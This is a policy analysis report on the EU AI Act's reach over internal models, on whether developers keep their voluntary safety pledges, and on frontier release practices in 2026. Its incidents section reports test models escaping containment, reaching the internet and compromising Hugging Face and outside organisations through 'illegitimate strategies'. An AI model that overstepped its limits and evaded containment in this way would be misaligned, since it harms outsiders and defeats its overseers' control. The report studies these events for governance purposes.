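A company's staff can do little with a model on its own, so most internal use would fall under the Act by this route. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover a company's weaker internal systems but not those built on its most powerful models.

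The argument has two weak points, one of which is geographical. If a company reserved the assistant for its staff in California, it would be harder to say that the company had put anything into service in the EU. Pistillo replies that the Act also covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU, for instance when the Paris office uses research that the assistant produced in California. But the connection to Europe is then weaker.

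The other is the third step, which relies on a recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, provided they are not essential for a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil relies on this exception when it advises that the Act generally does not apply to a model with only internal uses.

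Under Weil's two conditions, much of what AI companies do with internal models could still fall outside the exemption. If a developer's unreleased model writes much of the code for its chatbot, the company will find it increasingly hard to argue that the model isn't essential to the product. For models with systemic risk, a sentence in Recital 97 would also apply the duties at all times. The case for exempting internal models is therefore stronger for an ordinary company that uses a modest model to sort its invoices than for the developers covered by the Safety and Security chapter.

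Andrš (2026) similarly warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. She considers the question especially important because developers increasingly use AI to build more AI, which they can do without releasing anything.

### The research exemption

Even if the Act generally covers internal use, developers can appeal to two research exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed" and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A general model that also writes marketing copy has more than one purpose, so it would not qualify just because researchers use it.

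He also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at improving a product, which the Act's preamble treats separately. The Act does not define either kind, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include pilot plants and full-scale production. In AI, the equivalent of a laboratory experiment might be training a small model to deceive so that researchers can study deception safely. Using a model to make the company's next flagship model more capable would be product research.

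The comparison is helpful but not decisive. Some pure science is enormous, as Pistillo acknowledges, citing CERN's particle accelerator, so size is an unreliable test. The purpose of AI research is also hard to determine, because a discovery about how models learn may be used in a product a year later. The preamble to the EU's data protection law has a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work, and this interpretation would suit the companies much better.

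The second exception, Article 2(8), is more useful to them. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo thinks this covers the period before any use, internal or external, and ends when staff start using the model in their work. A company could reply that its engineers are still testing the model when they try it out. Developers often test a model and use it for work at the same time, so the boundary could be hard to find in practice.

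The European Commission applies the duties to more of a model's life than this exception suggests. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission interprets that life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and the duties apply throughout. This works reasonably well for a model that is later released, because the developer must then have managed the risks along the way. If the developer never releases the model, the Commission has to show that internal use was enough to bring it under the Act.

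### The incidents of summer 2026

Lawyers had mostly debated these questions in the abstract until July 2026. That month, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

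One of the models was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to Stan. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model of similar scale. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found, and says the models had resorted to illegitimate strategies to solve hard tasks.

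Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 9 September it had disclosed four such incidents.

### What the AI Office was told

Foo reported on 31 July that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies later gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and then sent its formal questions, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

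OpenAI filed a formal incident report, but Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. It is much less clear whether a breach involving only an unreleased model would have to be reported, because that depends on whether the Act covers internal models at all.

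OpenAI had another incident that autumn, known as RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not yet received a formal report. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. The EU code sets more precise deadlines, but they too start only once an incident counts as serious.

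### What a code centred on release can miss

The EU code covers a developer's internal use of a model, but the full risk assessment and the Model Report are due only when the model goes on the market. If OpenAI never put the research model on the market, the AI Office might never receive a report on it, even though it had done more damage than most released models.

Testing itself can also be dangerous, especially on the versions with few safeguards that testers are meant to use under the code. Companies need to contain a capable model well when it has few safeguards and is given a hacking task. The code is much less specific about protecting outsiders from a model under test than about protecting the weights from thieves.

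Near misses are another gap in the code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's investigation found that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. An escape that harms nobody outside the company does not clearly fit any of the code's categories of serious incident. Yet a report in May would have given officials, and perhaps other developers, several weeks' warning. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason.

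The AI Office could propose changes to the code to address these problems, such as a containment check before any test of a model's hacking abilities. The Commission allows for updates in response to new risks or experience with the rules. But each signatory would have to agree to the new text, and the companies with the most capable internal models would have the most to lose by signing it.

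## Do developers keep their voluntary commitments?

As far as outsiders can tell, the leading developers keep many of their voluntary commitments, while other signatories can demonstrate much less compliance. Clear breaches are hard to prove because most of the promises are vague and companies hold much of the evidence. It is easier to find promises that companies kept late or rewrote before they had to act on them. By July 2026, according to one panel of reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

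A company breaks a commitment if it does something it had ruled out or never does what it said it would. A company that is late still publishes the promised safety report or policy, though perhaps after people have started using the model. A company may also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first, and a study that checks conduct only against the current text would miss the change.

### The White House pledge

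Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept the 2023 White House pledge. They turned its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the pledge, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own documents, released by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, then settled the rest with their co-authors.

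The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both got 67%. Most of the others scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

The best-kept promise was to make AI-generated audio and images traceable, for instance with watermarks. Companies averaged 92% on it, but that figure is inflated because half of them made no models that generate audio or images and got full marks anyway. The eight that did averaged 84%, still higher than for any other promise.

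Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect threats from insiders. The next lowest score the researchers single out was 34%, for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws.

The indicators on testing matter most for release decisions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial tests covered all the dangers named in the pledge, and only they could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they had good commercial reasons to advertise.

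A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. The companies promised to report publicly on their models, but they did not agree to publish evidence that they were keeping the rest of the pledge, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

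The scores also don't show that the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. If so, the scores partly measure how far the White House had asked companies to do what they were already doing. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

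### Who published a safety framework on time?

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before they signed the pledge in May 2024, so they met the deadline without writing anything new. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the summit or as it opened. The deadline may well have influenced these three companies, since they are unlikely to have all finished in the same week by chance.

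xAI was late. It published a draft on 10 February and said it would produce a final version within three months, but that version is dated 20 August 2025, half a year after the summit.

Mistral and Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed as Zhipu.ai, had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were then almost 16 months past the deadline, long enough to call the promise broken. They are probably not the only ones, because at least 16 companies signed in Seoul, and Williams and Freund count only 12 companies with such frameworks in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. On that count, four or more signatories had nothing comparable.

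Mistral may have a framework that only the AI Office can see. That would satisfy the EU code but not the Seoul pledge, which was meant to make the thresholds public.

A developer may also publish a framework before fully implementing it. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's listing is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

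### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over a late safety report concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time. Google released it on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which the company normally describes a model and its safety tests. Within days, anyone could use the model for free.

Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, said in early April that Google considered the release experimental and would publish the card once the model was generally available. She said the company had already done safety tests, including adversarial ones. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and outside experts complained that it contained very little about the results of those tests.

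Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It also said that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

It is difficult to show that Google broke a promise, because neither the Seoul pledge nor the White House pledge sets a deadline for publishing test results after a release. But the parliamentarians had a good point about the purpose of the promises. Outsiders need a safety report most when people start using a model, and calling the release experimental did not make the model any less available. Google's statement that it had tested the model does not answer the complaint, which was mainly about what Google had told the public.

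Today Google would have less room for this argument, because California's SB 53 makes such a report due by the day of release.

### Independent grades in 2026

The most recent broad grading of developers is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Each company's overall score is its average across the six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

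| Developer | EU code | Seoul framework | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Refused | Published | D+ | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No public position | Promised, not published | F | D- | D- (0.88) |
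| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | Did not sign | F | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Published | D- | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No public position | Did not sign | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Signed | Promised, not published | F | F | F (0.33) |

Signing commitments is a poor predictor of a developer's grade. Mistral signed both the EU code and the Seoul pledge and came last, while Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth.

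The reviewers graded companies against what they considered adequate, a higher standard than the companies' own promises, so a developer could keep every promise and still get a D. Some of their findings do concern promises, however. No company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after staff had been using the model widely.

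Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might have given higher grades, especially for preparing for existential risks, where no company scored above a D+. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades, and it broadly matches the White House study, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led and Meta was some way behind.

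Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. The company said that businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models. This is a reasonable objection to some of the criteria, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. Other developers of open models, such as Meta, have published theirs.

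Other organisations test models rather than assess companies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a December comparison in which open-weight models behaved worst as autonomous agents. That result is little evidence of whether their developers keep their voluntary commitments.

### Are signatories following the EU code?

Outsiders have much less evidence about the EU code, because most of the documents go only to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute listed the code's commitments alongside its own indicators to help reviewers, but did not grade compliance with them.

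Some of its findings still suggest where signatories may fall short. The reviewers found that published thresholds are rarely quantitative, although the code asks for measurable ones. They also found that xAI, which signed the safety chapter, has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. If xAI's confidential framework has the same gap, the company is not following the chapter's most important rule.

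The institute also recorded, based on OpenAI's survey answers, that the company had no written requirement to report serious incidents to any outside body. This is surprising because OpenAI signed the code, which sets deadlines for such reports. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach a few months later, but a company without a written rule has to decide each time whether to report.

Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July, two days before the Commission could start imposing fines, that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the code. Officials can compare this account with the documents they hold. Everyone else has to rely on the company's description of itself, much as the White House study had to rely on companies' own documents.

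Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU, including incident reporting. This makes its legal position easier to follow, but readers can no longer assume that the company's best-known safety policy contains its binding promises.

### What smaller publishers say about the law

Thousands of smaller developers publish models without signing anything, and a study of Hugging Face gives some idea of how far the AI Act has affected what they write. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) covers the description pages of all public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on the platform up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Of more than 4.2 million pages, 1,394 (about one in 3,000) mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

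Two researchers sorted these pages by hand and found that 1,128 of them, or 81%, contained mostly short statements about compliance or responsibility. Typically the publisher said in a sentence or two that the model complied with the Act, or that compliance was up to whoever used it. Few explained how they had complied, so a reader could not check the claim.

Only nine pages included an argument that the Act did not apply. One publisher wrote that the model was exempt because its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, apparently unaware that this figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

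These statements are rare, but that is weak evidence that developers are not complying. Most of the pages describe small models, datasets or apps that the rules for general-purpose models do not cover, and publishers of free models are exempt from some of the paperwork. A developer may also meet a requirement without naming the law. Still, the study found that developers tend to offer assurances rather than evidence, the same practice that makes the large companies' promises hard to check.

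Other users rarely report alleged violations. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found only 15 discussions in which somebody did so, and a single user had started ten of them. In three of those ten, other users reported that person as a spammer.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic, the company with the best grades, has made the most important change to a promise so far. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version set safety levels for increasingly capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as a policy that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

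Anthropic's main reason is competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

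The company also found its thresholds hard to apply. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

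Finally, some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required at higher levels may be impossible for any company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which believes that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is currently impossible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by this point, but found that they had become more interested in competitiveness.

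### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Anthropic's new policy lists what the company will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger security against government spies is now only on the second list.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

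| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
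| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy does not list the last row, but it follows from the others. It is also the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The promises to delay therefore apply when a delay would put Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage, because it is far ahead or because its rivals are being just as careful.

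Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with plans to publish a list of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if those pose significant additional risks. The company's board and the trust that oversees it must approve the report if the company thinks the risk from the industry's models is high but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. Like any company, Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it added a statement saying so in April (Anthropic, 2026).

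### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic first changed its policy, then announced and explained the change, rather than openly releasing a model that the old policy would have forbidden. Williams and Freund point out that the commitment was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and a footnote in the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

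The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless consider the commitment broken, and that some have concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless. Anthropic had let people believe that it would pause, and it benefited from the trust this earned. Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct the impression.

The timing strengthens the critics' case. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that had only the higher threshold in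 the table above. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of the work that reaching the old threshold would have required.

Earlier, smaller changes had followed the same pattern. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its next security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to protect against. Anthropic listed all the changes publicly and had a defensible reason for each, but together they suggest that when it has trouble meeting a requirement, it is quite likely to change the requirement.

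### Is it better to rewrite a promise than to break it?

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment and say so. They prefer the third. Their first reaction to the new policy was negative, but they came to view it more positively, mainly because of the Risk Reports.

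Openly retreating from a commitment is better than maintaining a promise nobody intends to keep, because governments and the public at least know that they cannot count on Anthropic to stop by itself. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

But the argument is a better excuse for the retreat than a reason for the new policy. The commitment to pause was supposed to matter when competitors were moving fast and stopping was expensive. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who welcomed that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase alludes to Odysseus, whose ropes were useful because he could not untie them when he heard the sirens. Anthropic could have kept some demanding promises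 that did not depend on its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. They also think a company that sees collective action as the problem should campaign harder for regulation.

Some worried in March that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite of its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own. By July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta too. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. Anthropic is not responsible for all of this, since OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, well before Anthropic's rewrite. But if every company's safeguards depend on those of its competitors, one careless developer can allow all the others to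 weaken theirs.

A company cannot change a joint pledge by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic is still a signatory of the Seoul pledge, which promises to withhold dangerous models and makes no exception for what competitors do. This promise is hard to reconcile with a policy under which Anthropic might go ahead because other companies' models are just as dangerous. No government has said publicly whether it considers the two compatible.

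The EU code is harder to abandon because the AI Office can act on it. Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk under the code, so it could try to include a comparison with its competitors' models. The AI Office would then have to decide whether a risk becomes acceptable because another developer is already taking it.

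## Have codes and government testing changed how models are released?

Leading AI developers control access to their most capable models more tightly in late 2026 than they did two years earlier, but they don't release models less often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now give vetted security teams a version of a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. This practice is consistent with the EU code, but no code required it. The clearest delay came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for 13 days because of a request from the US government.

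### Are releases getting slower?

Anthropic's releases have sped up. From Claude 3 in March 2024 to Claude 4 in May 2025, the company released a new leading model every 111 days on average. Over its next four major releases, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the average fell to 65 days. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began during this second period, in August 2025, and Anthropic had signed the EU code.

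The gaps between some of the main releases since then have also been short.

| Developer | Release in 2026 | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, 7 April, selected partners only | – |
| Anthropic | Fable 5, 9 June | 63 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2, 9 November | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, about 23 April | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, 26 June, about 20 partners | 64 |
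| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, 9 July, general public | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October | – |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October, selected users | 15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | 21 |

The date for Fable 5.1 comes from mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, and the date for Argon comes from Google's list of updates. Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

Google had released its smaller models almost as quickly. Shao (2026) reports that the company released four versions of Gemini Flash in 106 days, the last two three weeks apart, while repeatedly delaying its flagship, Gemini Pro. In July, Google was aiming for new models "almost at a monthly cadence", according to 9to5Google (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said that the next generation of flagships would need much larger base models. The flagship's delay therefore seems to be due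 more to an engineering problem than to caution.

A company can test several models at once, so the gap between two releases doesn't show how long it tested either of them. Releasing four models in seven weeks could therefore be consistent with the EU code's example of 20 business days for most tests. A small model may also qualify for the code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. The exception would be harder to justify for Carbon, which scored nine points higher than Argon on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

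Some models are also on the market too briefly for the code's later duties to apply. From 15 December, Google will route all requests for Argon to Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Argon will have been generally available for nine weeks by then, so the code's six-monthly update to its Model Report would never fall due.

Developers rarely publish how long they test a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for one tester of GPT-4. OpenAI made its White House and Seoul pledges between those two launches, so neither pledge prevented testing time from shrinking.

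Developers sometimes delay a model and give safety as the reason. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests, pointing out that the company could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The European Commission's code, published just before Altman announced the delay, probably did not cause it. His reason would have applied without any code, and he had already postponed the same model in June because of an unexpected research result.

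Codes may still affect the timing of releases. Better tools and fiercer competition could have shortened the gaps between releases even if each risk assessment added a week. But according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report from November, officials in Brussels were still warning that competition was leading developers to release powerful models without sufficient safety testing.

### The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6

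On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed federal agencies to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before the agencies had finished the framework. The government asked the company to limit the release, and on 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners. US officials had approved each one individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

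Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI, the American testing body, then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it broadly the next day.

This delay is unusually easy to measure because OpenAI said publicly what it would have done otherwise. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes a post in which Altman wrote that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The public therefore waited 13 days longer, while approved partners had no delay. OpenAI's own engineers could presumably use the model throughout, so the delay probably did little to slow work on its successor.

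It is less certain how voluntary the delay was. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. Lutnick's department had issued its order against Anthropic's newest models two weeks before the preview, so OpenAI knew the government could act against a company that displeased it.

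The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Both are probably right that the government is pressuring companies, but fear does not explain all of OpenAI's behaviour. A source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models.

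In early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the finished framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that the government would not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't check which models it covers or whether a developer has followed it.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers in June to consider whether their launch timetables should include the 30 days. A company could avoid any delay by giving officials access while its own staff were still testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to the framework and then released new flagship models between 13 October and 18 November, so the framework has not visibly slowed them.

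### How Anthropic released Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a consortium called Project Glasswing, as described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). According to WaveSpeed, its members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

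Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare. The company also published a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as its first for a model it was not selling.

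The restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had at first considered the model too dangerous to release. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

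Anthropic attributes the change to better safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block potentially dangerous requests or answers.

No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless. For example, if a programmer asks Fable to look for memory errors in an ordinary web application, the request is very likely innocent, but the classifier may block it because it resembles the first step of an attack. With this safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier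 model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

The US export controls on foreign nationals took effect on 12 June, three days after the launch. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that they covered both versions and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

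Anthropic has kept the two versions separate since then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an older model answers many of the cybersecurity and biology questions that the public version's safeguards flag. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 or for adjusted safeguards. The company also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

### Did a code make Anthropic do it?

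The Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models comes closest to requiring what Anthropic did in April, since the company had said existing safeguards were not enough. The EU code also recognises staged access. But the stated reason for Project Glasswing was the poor state of the world's software, and neither code would have stopped Anthropic from doing something else, such as keeping the model entirely to itself.

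Scarce computing capacity is another possible reason for the first restriction, since a large model is expensive to run. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and afterwards they had to buy usage credits. But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why Anthropic now sells the model to everyone and blocks only certain subjects. The classifiers that block them also need computing power, and mistaken refusals annoy paying customers.

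Anthropic also had commercial reasons to start with a few partners. Describing a model as too dangerous for the public attracts attention, and Project Glasswing gave the company closer relationships with some of the largest buyers of AI. These advantages may have made the decision easier, but they don't explain the larger safety margin in Fable either.

Fear of liability is harder to separate from concern about security, because either would lead a company to build much the same classifiers. A company could expect lawsuits if its public model had helped somebody shut down a hospital, and California's law now penalises developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks.

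### Access at OpenAI, Google and Moonshot

OpenAI created a vetted-access programme two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. It published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The company wanted to help defenders use a model that could work on its own for hours or days, but acknowledged that the same abilities created new risks.

| Developer | What the public gets | What vetted users can get |
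|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable, with strict cyber and biology safeguards | Mythos, or other models with adjusted safeguards |
| OpenAI | The standard GPT model | Trusted access to it, or a separate cyber model |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | A "Cyber Permissive" version of Argon, and early access to some models |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, including the weights | The same weights |

In the spring OpenAI released the standard GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks before it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Security concerns therefore did not delay access for OpenAI's ordinary customers, whereas Anthropic's waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model.

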